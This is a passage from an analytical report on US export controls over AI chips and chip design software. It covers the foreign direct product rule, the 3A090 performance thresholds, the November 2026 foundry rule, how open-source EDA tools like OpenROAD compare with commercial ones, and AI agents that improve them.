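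It is unclear whether any Chinese chip designers moved to open tools because of the cutoff. The better evidence would be a commercial chip that a company moved from an American tool to an open one after May 2025. Download figures would not be enough, since a company may download OpenROAD only to test it. China has its own open projects, including iEDA, which Peng Cheng Laboratory and other research institutions developed, but that work began before the letters.

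The cutoff was also a weak test of demand for open tools, because it lasted only six weeks and installed commercial software kept working. A team close to tapeout had little reason to rebuild its design flow in that time, especially if its foundry supported only the commercial tools. A longer ban that covered expiring keys would put much more pressure on customers to switch, though they could choose Chinese commercial software over open tools.

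### Threats, bills and new rules since October 2025

In October 2025, after China announced wider controls on rare earths, President Trump threatened to restrict exports of "any and all critical software" from 1 November. He did not define the term. The May letters made chip design tools an obvious candidate, but the threat could have covered much other software.

Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to a truce in Busan, South Korea, at the end of October, which also led BIS to suspend its rule on affiliates of listed companies. The software restriction did not take effect on 1 November, and no known rule has imposed it since. In June 2026, an ESD Alliance webinar listed a possible extension of the Busan agreement among the developments for the industry to watch.

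Congress has also been working on export controls. According to the webinar, the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced 22 bills on 22 April 2026, many unanimously. The webinar's overview of legislation lists enforcement, traceability, remote access and AI chips, but does not mention design software. Some of the bills could become law through the annual defence authorisation act, which Congress often uses for export controls.

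*US Extends AI Export Controls to Chip Design Software* (Hart, 2026) reported in September 2026 that the United States had quietly expanded its controls to cover the design tools behind advanced chips. No official text is known to confirm this. BIS would normally publish a rule to expand the EAR, although the 2025 letters show that it can also act privately against particular companies. Without a rule or a company filing, Hart's report is not enough to show that the law changed.

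The summary of the November 2026 rule does not mention design software. The rule's changes affect chip design through foundries and packaging companies. According to Morrison Foerster, these companies must presume that certain advanced chips fall under the strictest export-control entry for AI chips, and the new limits on overcoming that presumption apply when BIS has not approved or authorised the designer.

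The November rule could still hinder a Chinese company that uses open tools. The company can download the software and finish a layout without asking permission, but a foundry outside China may have to treat the resulting chip as controlled.

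## Is a chip designed only with open tools free of US controls?

A powerful AI chip is usually still subject to US controls even if it was designed entirely with open tools. The exclusion for published software covers only the software. The chip is a separate item, so the foundry that ships it has to assess its export-control status separately.

The EAR can cover a chip made in a Taiwanese factory even if it never enters the United States. The foreign direct product rule extends the regulations to some foreign-made items because US software, technology or equipment was used to make them.

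### The two hooks of the foreign direct product rule

The rule is actually several rules that cover different products and customers. According to a notice in the Federal Register (2022), BIS gathered them in section 734.9 to clarify that they determine whether a foreign item is within the scope of the EAR.

The versions that matter most for chips have two hooks, and either one is enough. BIS's *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, in a text dated November 2024, sets them out:

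1. **Software or technology.** The item is a direct product of software or technology that is subject to the EAR and falls under a listed ECCN. The list includes 3D991, the usual entry for commercial design tools.
2. **The plant.** A plant outside the United States makes the item, and the plant or a "major component" of it is itself a direct product of listed US-origin software or technology. A major component is equipment essential to production, including testing equipment.

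Published design software cannot supply the first hook, because it is not subject to the EAR. A commercial router classified under 3D991 can. (A vendor's lawyer might object that the immediate product of a router is a layout file and not a chip, but with a published router the argument never gets that far.)

However, the first hook can also apply because of software or technology that other companies used or supplied. The foundry may use American software to prepare the masks, and the design may include circuit blocks from an American supplier whose technology falls under 3E991. A company that used only open tools can therefore rule out its own design software as the source of the first hook, but not the other software and technology that went into the chip.

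The November 2024 lists for Huawei and for AI chips omit entry 3D006. On a plain reading, a proprietary tool that moved from 3D991 to the stricter 3D006 would no longer supply the first hook under those lists. BIS may not have intended this.

The second hook usually decides whether the chip is subject to US controls. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) states that producing advanced-node chips "requires U.S. technology, software, and tools". A chipmaking machine built outside the United States still counts if it is a direct product of the listed US technology or software, and on a plain reading one essential machine is enough to bring the whole plant under the rule.

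### The versions for Huawei and for AI chips

The Huawei version applies to companies marked "footnote 1" on the Entity List. It covers any foreign-made item that meets either test, if the exporter knows that such a company is a party to the transaction or that the item will go into something the company makes, buys or orders. The rule has no performance threshold and covers even unfinished wafers. If Huawei designed a simple television chip with OpenROAD and ordered it from a Taiwanese factory that uses American equipment, the chip would be subject to the EAR.

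A similar version of the rule applies to companies marked "footnote 4" on the Entity List. BIS gave this designation to 13 Chinese entities involved in developing advanced computing chips when it added them to the list in October 2023.

The advanced computing version covers AI chips in entry 3A090, computers that contain them, and some related items, and it does not depend on a named customer. The 2024 text applied only if the item was going to certain countries or to a company headquartered in China or a similar destination. Morrison Foerster notes that the rule now applies worldwide.

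This version can also apply to technology that a Chinese-headquartered company develops for making a mask, wafer or die for a 3A090 chip, and here the choice of design tool matters. A finished layout seems to fit that description. If the company produced the layout with a commercial American tool, the file could be subject to the EAR before it left Shanghai, and sending it to a foundry abroad could need a licence. If the company used only published tools, those tools would not provide the first basis for control, and a design office is hard to describe as a plant. BIS has issued no known ruling on a layout made with open tools, and foundry data inside the file could complicate the answer.

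Publishing the layout would not free the chip either, because the chip is hardware.

### How 3A090 measures a chip

BIS created the controls on AI chips in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). A year later, it learned that some chips below the thresholds could train AI models nearly as well as the controlled ones, and it rewrote the thresholds in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023).

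The main measure is total processing performance (TPP). The formula counts multiply-accumulate operations, in which a chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third:

TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-accumulates per second × bit length

The formula includes the 2 because the industry counts each multiply-accumulate as two operations. Datasheet figures already include this doubling, so TPP is the advertised trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that performs 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers has a TPP of 600 × 8 = 4,800. If a chip works at several bit lengths, the highest result counts. Nvidia's A100, a data-centre chip from 2020, performs 312 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, which gives 4,992.

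The second measure is performance density, which is TPP divided by the area in square millimetres of the chip's logic dies, counting only dies with fin or gate-all-around transistors. It keeps a company from avoiding the control by selling several smaller chips with the same performance for their area.

In February 2025 BIS reprinted the entry with a correction. A data-centre chip falls under 3A090.a if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density at least 5.92. Paragraph 3A090.b covers somewhat weaker chips. BIS mentions no change to these figures in its summary of the November 2026 rule. (Readers of that rule will find "SI", for "Super Intelligence", where earlier rules had "AI". An executive order changed the term.)

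The table applies the thresholds to four imaginary data-centre chips. The transistor estimates assume 90 million transistors per square millimetre, which is roughly right for a 7-nanometre process.

| Operations at 8 bits | Logic die area | TPP | Density | Estimated transistors | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 trillion per second | 600 mm² | 4,800 | 8.0 | 54 billion | 3A090.a |
| 300 trillion per second | 400 mm² | 2,400 | 6.0 | 36 billion | 3A090.a |
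| 300 trillion per second | 500 mm² | 2,400 | 4.8 | 45 billion | 3A090.b |
| 150 trillion per second | 200 mm² | 1,200 | 6.0 | 18 billion | Neither |

Halving the first chip's performance to a TPP of 2,400 would not be enough to take it out of 3A090. At that level, the company would also have to spread the logic over more than 1,500 square millimetres to bring the density below 1.6, the lower limit of 3A090.b. That would require several large dies and make the chip much more expensive.

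### Ordering the accelerator from Taiwan

A Shanghai company that is not on the Entity List designs the first chip in the table with open tools, assuming the tools can handle the design. It sends the layout to a foundry in Taiwan and asks for delivery in China.

The foundry's plant contains American equipment, so the second hook applies. The chip's TPP of 4,800 exactly meets the threshold for 3A090.a. The chip is subject to the EAR, and the foundry needs a licence to ship it to China. The licence requirement also covers companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, so delivery to a subsidiary in Singapore would not avoid it. The licence exception for developing and manufacturing advanced chips does not help, because it excludes the same companies.

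The foundry could apply for a licence. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain chips going to China and Macau. But its conditions are easier for an American vendor to meet than for a Chinese designer. Shipments of the product to China and Macau may not exceed 50 percent of the amount shipped to customers for use in the United States, so the limit for an accelerator with no American customers is zero. The Chinese order also must not use foundry capacity that would otherwise serve American users.

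None of these steps involves the design tool. If the company had used Cadence software, the first basis for control might also have applied, but the foundry would need the same licence.

### Why foundries have to presume the worst

The example so far has assumed that the foundry knows the chip's performance, but foundries often know only what the customer has told them. In 2023 BIS told foundries to be suspicious of any product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that feeds data to AI chips. BIS later found that chips with fewer transistors could also meet the 3A090 thresholds, and that customers might misstate what their chips could do. A contract might forbid the foundry from analysing the design file, and performance is hard to judge from the file. A customer could also order lower-performance dies and have another company combine them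 in a more powerful package.

The January 2025 rule therefore relies on facts that the manufacturers can check. When a foundry or packaging company wants to ship an advanced logic chip, it must presume that the chip falls under 3A090.a and is for data centres. As in section 744.23, that means 16/14 nanometres or below, or fin or gate-all-around transistors. The presumption binds only foundries and packaging companies, and originally they had three ways to overcome it:

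- **A trusted designer.** An approved or authorised designer states the chip's TPP and density. BIS's initial approved list had 33 companies, including Nvidia, Apple and MediaTek. Other designers with headquarters in Taiwan or certain allied countries could qualify as authorised if they gave the foundry information to report to BIS. Since April 2026 they must also have applied for approval, and the authorised status ends 180 days after the application.
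- **The foundry's own count.** The foundry packages the chip outside China and other arms-embargoed destinations, and attests that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors. If the package has no HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. (The text gives no separate figure for 2028.)
- **An approved packager's count.** A packaging company on BIS's list makes the same attestation.

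The foundry can estimate a chip's transistor count by multiplying the die area by the greatest density the process allows. If the estimate is over the limit but the real count may be lower, the foundry can use standard design-checking software to count the transistors from the GDS layout file. A layout from OpenROAD works as well for this as one from Cadence. Even if a company published its Verilog, its layout and every script, so that anyone could work out the chip's performance, the foundry would still have to use one of the listed routes.

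A Chinese-headquartered company cannot be an approved or authorised designer. BIS reasoned that such companies might face "significant pressure to provide inaccurate information" in order to get access to advanced foundries. These companies could still use the two transistor counts until November 2026.

### What changed on 19 November 2026

The new rule closed both of those routes to designers if they or their ultimate parents are based in China, Russia or another country in the US groups of concern, or in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. These designers can now use only the trusted-designer route. The South Korean news article *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026) describes the change as a response to Chinese-owned shell companies in South-east Asia that might split designs to stay below the transistor limit.

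The full-size accelerator has an estimated 54 billion transistors, so it was already too big for the routes based on transistor count. The change matters more for the last chip in the table, which has 18 billion transistors and a TPP of 1,200. Before 19 November, a Taiwanese foundry could have packaged that chip, attested to its transistor count and shipped it to an ordinary customer in Shanghai without a licence. Now the foundry has to treat it as an AI chip under 3A090.a, although the formula puts it well below the threshold.

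The presumption also affects small companies with no Chinese owner, which may be among the more likely users of free tools. A Singaporean start-up that designs a modest 12-nanometre chip with OpenROAD can no longer rely on the foundry's count. It can apply to become an approved designer, since BIS bars only companies tied to Macau or arms-embargoed countries from the list. However, the application takes work, and approval is uncertain.

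Foundries reacted quickly to the rule. TSMC ordered a halt to affected jobs at 16 nanometres and below unless customers obtained US licences, according to two people familiar with the matter cited in a Reuters report that The Straits Times carried as *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026). It also told staff to look more closely at customers' parent companies, major shareholders, packaging providers and shipping routes, including for orders placed through overseas subsidiaries. A separate source told Reuters that some Chinese AI chip designers still had access to TSMC's 7-nanometre process before the rule.

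Morales (2026), in *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*, warns that phone, television and car chips may also be affected, because many everyday chips use the 16- and 14-nanometre processes, which are about a decade old.

Chinese designers can generally still order chips at 28 and 40 nanometres, provided the chips do not use HBM or advanced packaging, according to The Straits Times. The presumption does not apply to chips made on these older processes, but the TPP formula does. A 28-nanometre chip with a TPP of 4,800 would still fall under 3A090.a, though reaching that level would be hard because the older transistors are much larger and use more power.

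### Ordering the same chip from a factory in China

The Shanghai company could instead take its layout to a Chinese foundry, whose plant probably contains American machines, many of them bought before the controls began. If so, the second hook applies here too, and the finished accelerator can be subject to the EAR without leaving China. The licence requirement covers transfers within a country, so on paper the foundry needs a US licence to hand the chip to its customer.

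BIS has little power to enforce this between two Chinese companies, but it can put pressure on others. In May 2025 it issued guidance warning that using advanced Chinese chips, including some of Huawei's Ascend AI processors, could violate the EAR, because Chinese companies had probably designed or made them with US software, technology or equipment. A cloud company with business in the United States has much more reason to take such a warning seriously than a Chinese state laboratory does.

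US policy toward chip factories in China relies mainly on limiting what they can buy. The 2022 rule restricted chipmaking equipment and American help for advanced factories. In December 2024 BIS added controls on more equipment and new foreign direct product rules, which can cover machines made outside the United States and are meant to impair advanced-node production by countries and companies of concern. A factory that cannot get enough machines, spare parts or service will produce fewer good chips, whatever design software its customers use.

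High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is also controlled, under paragraph 3A090.c, and sending it to China generally needs a licence. The Shanghai company can freely download routing software, but it still has to get HBM for its accelerator from a Chinese maker or from stock already in the country.

In this version of the example, open tools remove one obstacle, the licence that section 744.23 would require for a commercial tool. They therefore offer a greater legal advantage for an order in China than for one in Taiwan, where that requirement does not apply.

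### Where the design tool decides the answer

Since either hook is enough, avoiding American design software changes a chip's status only if the second hook also doesn't apply. This would require a factory with no essential equipment derived from the listed US technology or software. If a Chinese company built such a factory, an accelerator designed with a commercial American tool could still be subject to the EAR through the first hook. An accelerator designed with published tools might not be, provided no other listed software or technology triggered that hook, and a buyer in a third country could then use it with less legal risk. BIS's account of how much advanced production depends on US tools suggests that this case is still hypothetical for leading AI chips.

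The table compares the two kinds of tool for a Chinese company that is not on the Entity List and wants to make the full-size accelerator, assuming no other listed US software or technology is involved.

| Link in the chain | Commercial US tool under 3D991 | Published tools only |
|---|---|---|
| Getting the tool, for production in Taiwan | No licence | No licence |
| Getting the tool, for production in China | Licence | No licence |
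| Sending the layout to a foundry abroad | May need a licence | Probably no licence |
| Receiving the chip from a foundry with US equipment | Licence | Licence |
| Receiving the chip from a factory with no covered equipment | May need a licence | Probably no licence |
| Importing HBM for the package | Licence | Licence |
| Supplying controlled machines to a Chinese advanced-node factory | Licence | Licence |

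## Could open tools design a leading AI chip?

Today's open tools almost certainly can't lay out the accelerator in the previous examples to a standard that an advanced foundry would accept, although the examples were written on the assumption that they could. The accelerator has about 54 billion transistors. The largest chip known to have come from an entirely open design flow has about 11 million, and its manufacturing process belongs to a generation that was new around 2001.

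### The largest and most advanced open designs

That chip is Basilisk, a single-core 64-bit processor that can run Linux. Sauter, Benz and colleagues (2025), from ETH Zurich and the University of Bologna, report measurements of the finished chip in *Basilisk*. They designed it using Yosys, OpenROAD and an open PDK for a 130-nanometre process at IHP, a German research institute. The chip covers 34 square millimetres and runs at 62 MHz at its normal voltage. Its size is 2.7 million gate equivalents, each the area of a simple four-transistor gate, which gives the figure of about 11 million transistors. The next-largest chip in the team's comparison has about a fifth as much logic.

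Nvidia's B200, an AI accelerator from 2024, has 208 billion transistors on two dies, about 19,000 times as many. TSMC makes it on a 4-nanometre-class process. Later accelerators are larger.

The ratio overstates the difficulty somewhat, because nobody lays out a chip of that size all at once. An AI accelerator repeats a few blocks many times, so engineers lay out each block once, copy it and connect the copies. An open tool would therefore have to handle one block at a time, and then the wiring, clock and power supply of the whole chip.

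Reports of open designs on newer processes mostly concern layouts. *The OpenROAD Project* reports that the tool first produced a layout that passed GlobalFoundries' 12-nanometre design rules in July 2020. The trade site Analog IC Tips credits OpenROAD with more than 600 tapeouts at nodes from 180 down to 12 nanometres, but the documentation of OpenROAD itself places its 600-plus tapeouts on SkyWater's 130-nanometre and GlobalFoundries' 180-nanometre processes. A tapeout also only means that the design went to the factory. Among chips that someone has made and measured after an entirely open flow, 130 nanometres appears to be the most advanced process on record, though companies may have newer ones that they have not published. (Researchers go further on paper: *Design Space Exploration of Backside Clock Meshes* (2026) uses OpenROAD with a research kit for a 2-nanometre gate-all-around process.)

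Open circuit designs are much more advanced than open design tools. *Toward Open-Source Chiplets for HPC and AI* (Scheffler, Benz and colleagues, 2025) reviews Occamy, a chip for AI and scientific computing with 432 small cores on two 12-nanometre dies. Its RTL is open, but its layout relied mostly on commercial products. According to *Occamy* (2025), the team used Synopsys's Fusion Compiler, standard cells from Arm and memory interfaces from Rambus.

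The same group calculates that Ogopogo, its 7-nanometre concept, would fit 19 percent more computing power into a given area than the B200, after adjusting for the difference in process. Nobody has built Ogopogo, but the calculation suggests that a lack of good open architectures is not the main obstacle. Scheffler and colleagues also observe that the more of a project is open, the further its performance falls behind the best commercial chips. The systems laid out with open tools so far have at most a few processing elements.

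### Measured comparisons with commercial tools

Published comparisons are scarce, probably because the standard licences for commercial tools forbid benchmarking.

For synthesis, *ForgeEDA* (2025) compares Yosys with Synopsys's Design Compiler on 20 designs. Yosys failed on four of them because of limits in its Verilog parser. On the other 16, its circuits were on average 1.77 times as large as Design Compiler's, and signals took 1.20 times as long to pass through them. Both figures are pre-layout estimates.

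Ordinary engineering work can close part of this gap. The Basilisk team wrote a new front end that lets Yosys read industrial code directly, and tuned the synthesis scripts for its processor. These changes cut the logic area from 1.8 to 1.1 million gate equivalents and raised the estimated clock speed from 33 to 77 MHz. Engineers can compare speeds across manufacturing processes by counting how many gates a signal can pass through in one clock period. Basilisk's period is 51 gates long, against 46 for a related chip that used commercial tools, so the open flow made Basilisk about 11 percent slower on this measure.

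*Using Open Source EDA Tools in ASICs for HEP* (2025) compares complete open-source and commercial design flows on three blocks, using the same IHP process and identical constraints. The open flow produced functional digital designs at 50 MHz, but the commercial flow's designs were smaller and used less power. An oscillator also took more manual tuning with the open tools. The paper recommends open tools for teaching, prototypes and early exploration, and commercial tools for designs with strict targets.

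The evidence at a smaller node comes from ASAP7, a predictive kit for an imaginary 7-nanometre process. *GoalEvolve* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses it to compare OpenROAD with an unnamed commercial flow on eight designs. The comparison covers the stage after placement, when the tool resizes gates and adds buffers so that signals arrive on time. The commercial flow used 0.25 to 33 percent less power on all eight designs, while OpenROAD came closer to its timing targets on three. The designs had 20,000 to 313,000 cells, whereas a block in a large commercial chip can have several million.

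A determined designer could accept differences of this size, because a chip that is larger or uses more power still works, though it costs more to make and run. Doing without what a foundry and its partners supply is much harder.

### What is missing

Open tools are strongest at tasks that require nothing from a foundry. Verilator, which chip companies routinely use to simulate designs, needs only the Verilog code. Yu and Ren, who work at Nvidia, write in *Autonomous Evolution of EDA Tools* (2026) that ABC, the logic-optimisation program used by the open synthesis tool Yosys, is the standard research platform in both universities and industry. Placement and routing tools depend much more on the foundry's manufacturing process. OpenROAD has a strong record in research, teaching and small chips on old processes, and some companies have adopted it, but it is not known to have produced the final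 layout of any leading AI chip.

#### Certified final checks

A foundry will not make an advanced chip until the layout has passed its final checks, called sign-off. The foundry writes its manufacturing rules into a "deck", a set of instructions for particular commercial checking tools.

Even a very slow chip can depend on commercial tools. *Lifetime-Aware Design for Item-Level Intelligence at the Extreme Edge* (2025) describes a small processor that had to run at only 10 kHz. Researchers laid it out entirely with OpenROAD for a non-silicon process at Pragmatic Semiconductor, but they used commercial tools for the final checks because the foundry's decks had no open version.

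Foundries certify a tool for each process separately, and the work goes roughly like this:

1. The foundry expresses its rules and models in a form that the tool can read.
2. It runs test layouts that contain known errors and confirms that the tool finds all of them without rejecting good patterns.
3. For tools that predict speed and power, it compares the predictions with a trusted reference and with measurements from real chips.
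4. It repeats the tests when the process or the tool changes.

An open project could not qualify even a flawless checker on its own, because the rules, test layouts and measurements belong to the foundry. The foundry also has to be willing to rely on the checker's results. A missed error can ruin a set of masks that costs millions of dollars, so the foundry has little reason to accept a new tool unless important customers ask for it. Kahng, who leads OpenROAD's development, wrote in 2022 that only foundry-qualified proprietary tools could correctly analyse designs at advanced nodes. He expected foundry support for open tools to grow as users of those tools demanded it.

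A tool's track record also matters. Kahng quotes Charles Alpert of Cadence, who proposed that a tool is not fully robust until it has been used for 10,000 tapeouts. OpenROAD's 600 tapeouts are a respectable start, but they used processes with far simpler design rules than those for a leading AI chip.

#### The PDK

A customer of an advanced foundry can try to use the foundry's confidential process design kit with open tools. OpenROAD's developers have done this at 12, 16, 22, 55 and 65 nanometres to compare their results with those of commercial tools. But they can't publish the files that connect OpenROAD to those kits, so every other user has to get access separately and write the files themselves.

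Confidentiality also slows development. When someone finds a routing problem on the public SkyWater process, they can post the failing design and anyone can work on it. On a confidential process, the bug report may reveal foundry data. Most public research on small nodes therefore uses predictive kits.

#### Memory interfaces and other licensed blocks

An AI accelerator needs a fast connection to its high-bandwidth memory. Much of the difficulty is in the PHY, the partly analogue circuit that sends and receives the electrical signals. In Occamy, the memory interface takes up a quarter of each compute die and must run at 3.2 gigabits per second per pin.

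Most design teams buy the physical layer (PHY) of the memory interface. The supplier lays it out for one manufacturing process, makes test chips and corrects the circuit until it works reliably with the memory makers' products. An open Verilog file can describe the controller that schedules reads and writes, but the PHY is a physical layout, and moving it to another foundry requires repeating much of the supplier's work.

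#### Multipatterning and packaging

Open routers can probably handle simple multipatterning. GlobalFoundries' 12-nanometre process splits some of its finest layers across two masks, and OpenROAD has produced a layout for it that breaks no design rules. A 7-nanometre process without extreme-ultraviolet machines can need more exposures per layer and has stricter rules about which shapes may share a mask. Developers can take the algorithms from published research, but they need the foundry's confidential rules to test them properly.

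Open packaging tools are at an earlier stage. Jiang, Kahng and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Sustainable and Transparent Benchmarking for Academic Physical Design Research*, found no durable open flow for chips made of two dies bonded face to face, and released one. The flow treats each bond between the dies as a special via, the vertical link between two metal layers, so an ordinary router can connect cells on different dies without changes to its code. It uses adapted research kits, and its developers say they did not aim for the best possible results. A leading accelerator also has to connect its processor dies to stacks of memory from another company, and the tools for this need data from the foundry, the packaging firm and the memory maker.

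### Can AI agents write the missing parts?

Several groups have used AI agents to improve open EDA code since the start of 2026. The work suits agents because a computer can compile each change, test whether it is correct and measure the resulting circuit. The work also depends on open source, since outsiders can't edit the code of a commercial tool.

Yu and Ren used AI agents to modify their version of ABC, which has 1.2 million lines of code. One agent planned changes and three others rewrote different parts of the program. After every change, a formal check tested whether the output circuits still computed the same functions as the input circuits, and the system rejected any version that failed. The final version scored 8.3 percent better than the starting version on a combined measure of area and delay, and the model fees came to about $2,400. The starting version already included several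 research tools written by people, which had improved the score by more than the agents did.

The agents were good at refining methods that already existed in ABC but failed more often when they tried entirely new algorithms. This limit may no longer hold, because the experiment used Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, and much stronger models have appeared since.

Coding agents have also modified OpenROAD. *Automated QoR improvement in OpenROAD with coding agents* (Ghose, Jang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes its own documentation of the source code, plans changes using research papers and then edits the program. One change to the placement code shortened the wiring on 10 of 12 comparable test cases, by up to 5.9 percent. Another reduced power in all nine tests, by about 2 to 19 percent, but lengthened the clock period by 1 to 10 percent. *GR-Evolve* (Jafri and Chhabria,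 2026) describes agents that rewrite the global router separately for each chip. The global router is the program that plans rough paths for the wires. Across seven designs, the rewriting reduced wire length by up to 8.72 percent.

Liu and colleagues, at Fudan University in Shanghai, tried to close the gap with the commercial flow. In each round, a "Teacher" agent identifies the target that OpenROAD misses by the most and chooses a part of the source code to change. Four "Student" agents then write different changes, compile their own copies and run the design through the rest of the test flow. The system keeps the most useful versions and a record of failed ideas.

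The table gives total power and total lateness for four of the eight designs. Total lateness is the sum of how late each late signal arrives. Lower is better for both.

| Design | Default OpenROAD | Commercial flow | OpenROAD after the agents' changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ariane, a processor | 658 mW; 7,568 ns | 641 mW; 1,850 ns | 606 mW; 689 ns |
| JPEG, an image encoder | 294 mW; 49 ns | 250 mW; 53 ns | 271 mW; 51 ns |
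| MemPool, a many-core processor | 279 mW; 3,680 ns | 186 mW; 1,850 ns | 253 mW; 2,715 ns |
| NVDLA-A, part of an AI accelerator | 165 mW; 203 ns | 126 mW; 294 ns | 145 mW; 91 ns |

The agents closed 62 percent of the gap with the commercial flow on the four designs where OpenROAD's main weakness was power, and they beat the commercial flow on the two where it was timing. MemPool needed improvement in both, and the improved tool's version still used 36 percent more power than the commercial tool's. Code that the agents had developed on an encryption circuit also improved timing on all seven other designs, so the changes were not specific to that circuit.

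Extra computing time explains some of the timing gains. When the researchers let the default tool repeat its optimisation for a comparable time on five designs, its versions had better timing than the agents' in three cases but used more power in all five. The experiment also ended at global routing, before the tool draws the final wires, and it used a manufacturing process that no factory runs.

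Results like these make it likely that agents can supply much of the missing software. Better parsers, placement methods, multipatterning algorithms and packaging flows are all code, as is the engine of a design-rule checker, and developers can test at least early versions of them on public kits.

Agents can increasingly design the circuits too. The survey *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes Design Conductor 2.0, a group of agents that started from a research paper and designed an accelerator for running language models. In *The Era of Vibe Tapeout* (2026), a general-purpose coding agent took two signal converters and a clock generator from written specifications to layouts that passed the final checks on SkyWater's open 130-nanometre process. A memory PHY contains related circuits, so agents may eventually be able to lay one out. The team would still have to make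 test chips to learn whether the PHY worked at full speed with real memory.

Because commercial PDK files are confidential, the same project's researchers could not show them to AI models in the cloud. For a commercial 65-nanometre process, they instead tested open-weight models on their own computers. A company with an advanced PDK could try the same approach. It could also have an agent translate the foundry's rule deck into a form that an open checker can read, if its contract allowed this.

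The foundry would still have to test the translated deck and agree to trust it. AI could greatly reduce that work, but it can't generate the foundry's measurements from public information or make the decision for the foundry. A foundry whose customers had lost access to commercial tools would have more reason to cooperate than TSMC has today.

Commercial suppliers are using AI as well. Uko (2026), in *OpenAI and Synopsys partner to build "GPT-Synopsys" for autonomous chip design*, reports on a specialised model that will operate Synopsys's tools. Downing (2026), in *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026*, reports that all three big suppliers now offer agents, but that these still rely on the companies' older tools. Those tools already have the foundries' certification and data. Open tools could therefore become good enough for many more chips while remaining well behind the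 commercial ones.

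## Do open releases weaken controls on AI chips that work through design software?

Some US restrictions aim to limit China's AI computing power by withholding the electronic design automation (EDA) software that engineers need to design AI chips. These controls hurt a company only if it lacks a good substitute. An open release therefore weakens them only by what it adds to the company's other options, so even a capable tool may have little effect if the company already has similar software.

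Take a Chinese company on the Entity List that would need 12 months to lay out an AI chip with current American tools. With an old American program and several Chinese ones it needs 18 months, so the control costs it six. An open project then releases a better timing optimiser, the company works it into its design flow, and the job takes 17 months. The release has removed one month of the control's effect. If the company had started with much worse tools and needed 30 months, the same optimiser might have saved five. (These numbers are invented. Nobody is known to have published real ones.)

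The same measure applies to each new version of an open tool. Nobody can recall the copies of OpenROAD already in China, so the next release can weaken the controls only through its improvements on those copies.

### Three buyers

#### A leading AI chip firm

Huawei's suppliers, for example, have needed a licence to send it American design tools since 2019, but it has had other options. Richardson and Aarne, in *Holes In the Chip Design Software Export Controls*, consider older licences, unlicensed copies and purchases through intermediaries. Unlicensed copies become less useful over time because foundries update their process design kits (PDKs) about once a month, by the article's estimate, and an old copy of a tool becomes incompatible with the newer kits.

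Chinese commercial tools are becoming a more important option. According to TechNode's *Huawei connects Chinese chip-design tools in real-world project* (2026), Huawei has linked programs from several Chinese suppliers into a working chain and tested it on a real chip project. One supplier, Phlexing, provides a program that calculates the resistance and capacitance of a chip's wires and another that checks the chip's power supply. Phlexing's chairman called the chain the industry's first successful integration of domestic tools. The report does not give the manufacturing node, so it does not show that the chain can handle a leading AI chip.

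Huawei also brought foundries and packaging companies into the project, and open tools lack that cooperation at advanced nodes. Huawei could connect OpenROAD to a Chinese foundry's confidential PDK, and AI coding agents would reduce the work involved, but it already has suppliers who do similar work with the foundries' help. Open tools probably add little to its final layouts, but they may add more in simulation and early research, where they need less from a foundry. There is no public account of which tools Huawei uses for each step, so these are judgements based on the state of the tools.

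#### A start-up on a mature process

A small Shenzhen company that designs a sensor chip at 130 nanometres could gain much more. *How Public Investment Has Grown Open Silicon*, an article paid for by NLnet, a Dutch foundation that funds open-source work, reports that people in the industry quote commercial licence fees of around a million euros per engineer per year. Suppliers may cut that price by 99 percent or more, to about €10,000 or less, but they decide who gets the discount, and a new company may not be able to count on one.

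Free tools could determine whether this company makes a chip at all. Google's programme for open designs has received more than 600 submissions from 19 countries and manufactured 360 of them. The tools may also soon work for somewhat newer processes. Scheffler and colleagues used commercial layout software for their AI chip Occamy, but in 2025 they reported that they were using open tools to lay out its cluster of cores at 22 nanometres.

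An ordinary start-up can buy the American tools without a licence. Its obstacle is the price, so open tools save it money without weakening any export control. If BIS put the start-up on the Entity List, open tools would help it keep working, which would weaken the control somewhat. Even then, a sensor chip adds almost nothing to a country's AI computing power.

#### A Chinese EDA company

The BSD and Apache licences let a toolmaker copy open code into a closed product and sell it, which the GPL forbids. A chip designer usually doesn't need to use the code this way.

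Empyrean, the largest Chinese supplier, spent 411 million yuan on research and development in the first half of 2026, or 72.6 percent of its 566 million yuan in revenue. It made a net loss of about 45 million yuan. These figures come from *华大九天上半年营收同比增长12.95% 市场份额居本土EDA企业首位*, an August 2026 report in the Chinese financial newspaper 证券时报.

Empyrean is also buying other companies. Li (2026) reports in *China's Empyrean Tech targets digital EDA gaps* that it plans to take control of a specialist in logic optimisation. *Empyrean's EDA acquisitions could give Korean chip designers cheaper tools* (Li, 2026) describes the company's latest deals as filling gaps in verification, placement and routing, and logic optimisation.

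Verilator, OpenROAD and ABC provide open-source code in all of these areas. Empyrean could have built on any of them for free, yet it was willing to pay 219 million yuan for Easy-Logic alone. This suggests that the free code did not meet its needs, although an acquisition also brings staff, customers and a tested product.

Open code may still save Chinese toolmakers some work, for example by giving them a standard file reader or a method to compare with their own. How much of it their products contain is unknown. They also have other sources of expertise. Kleinhans lists Chinese toolmakers founded by former executives of Synopsys and Cadence. One of them, UniVista, tried to buy the British firm Pulsic, but the UK government blocked the deal in 2022 on national security grounds. If governments cut off more of these sources, open code becomes more valuable to the companies that depended on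 them.

### Can the US restrict leading tools and pay for open ones?

Kleinhans argues that the United States and its allies can withhold the tools for the most advanced chips, where three suppliers dominate, while supporting open tools for older processes, where cheaper design would help industry, medicine and the military.

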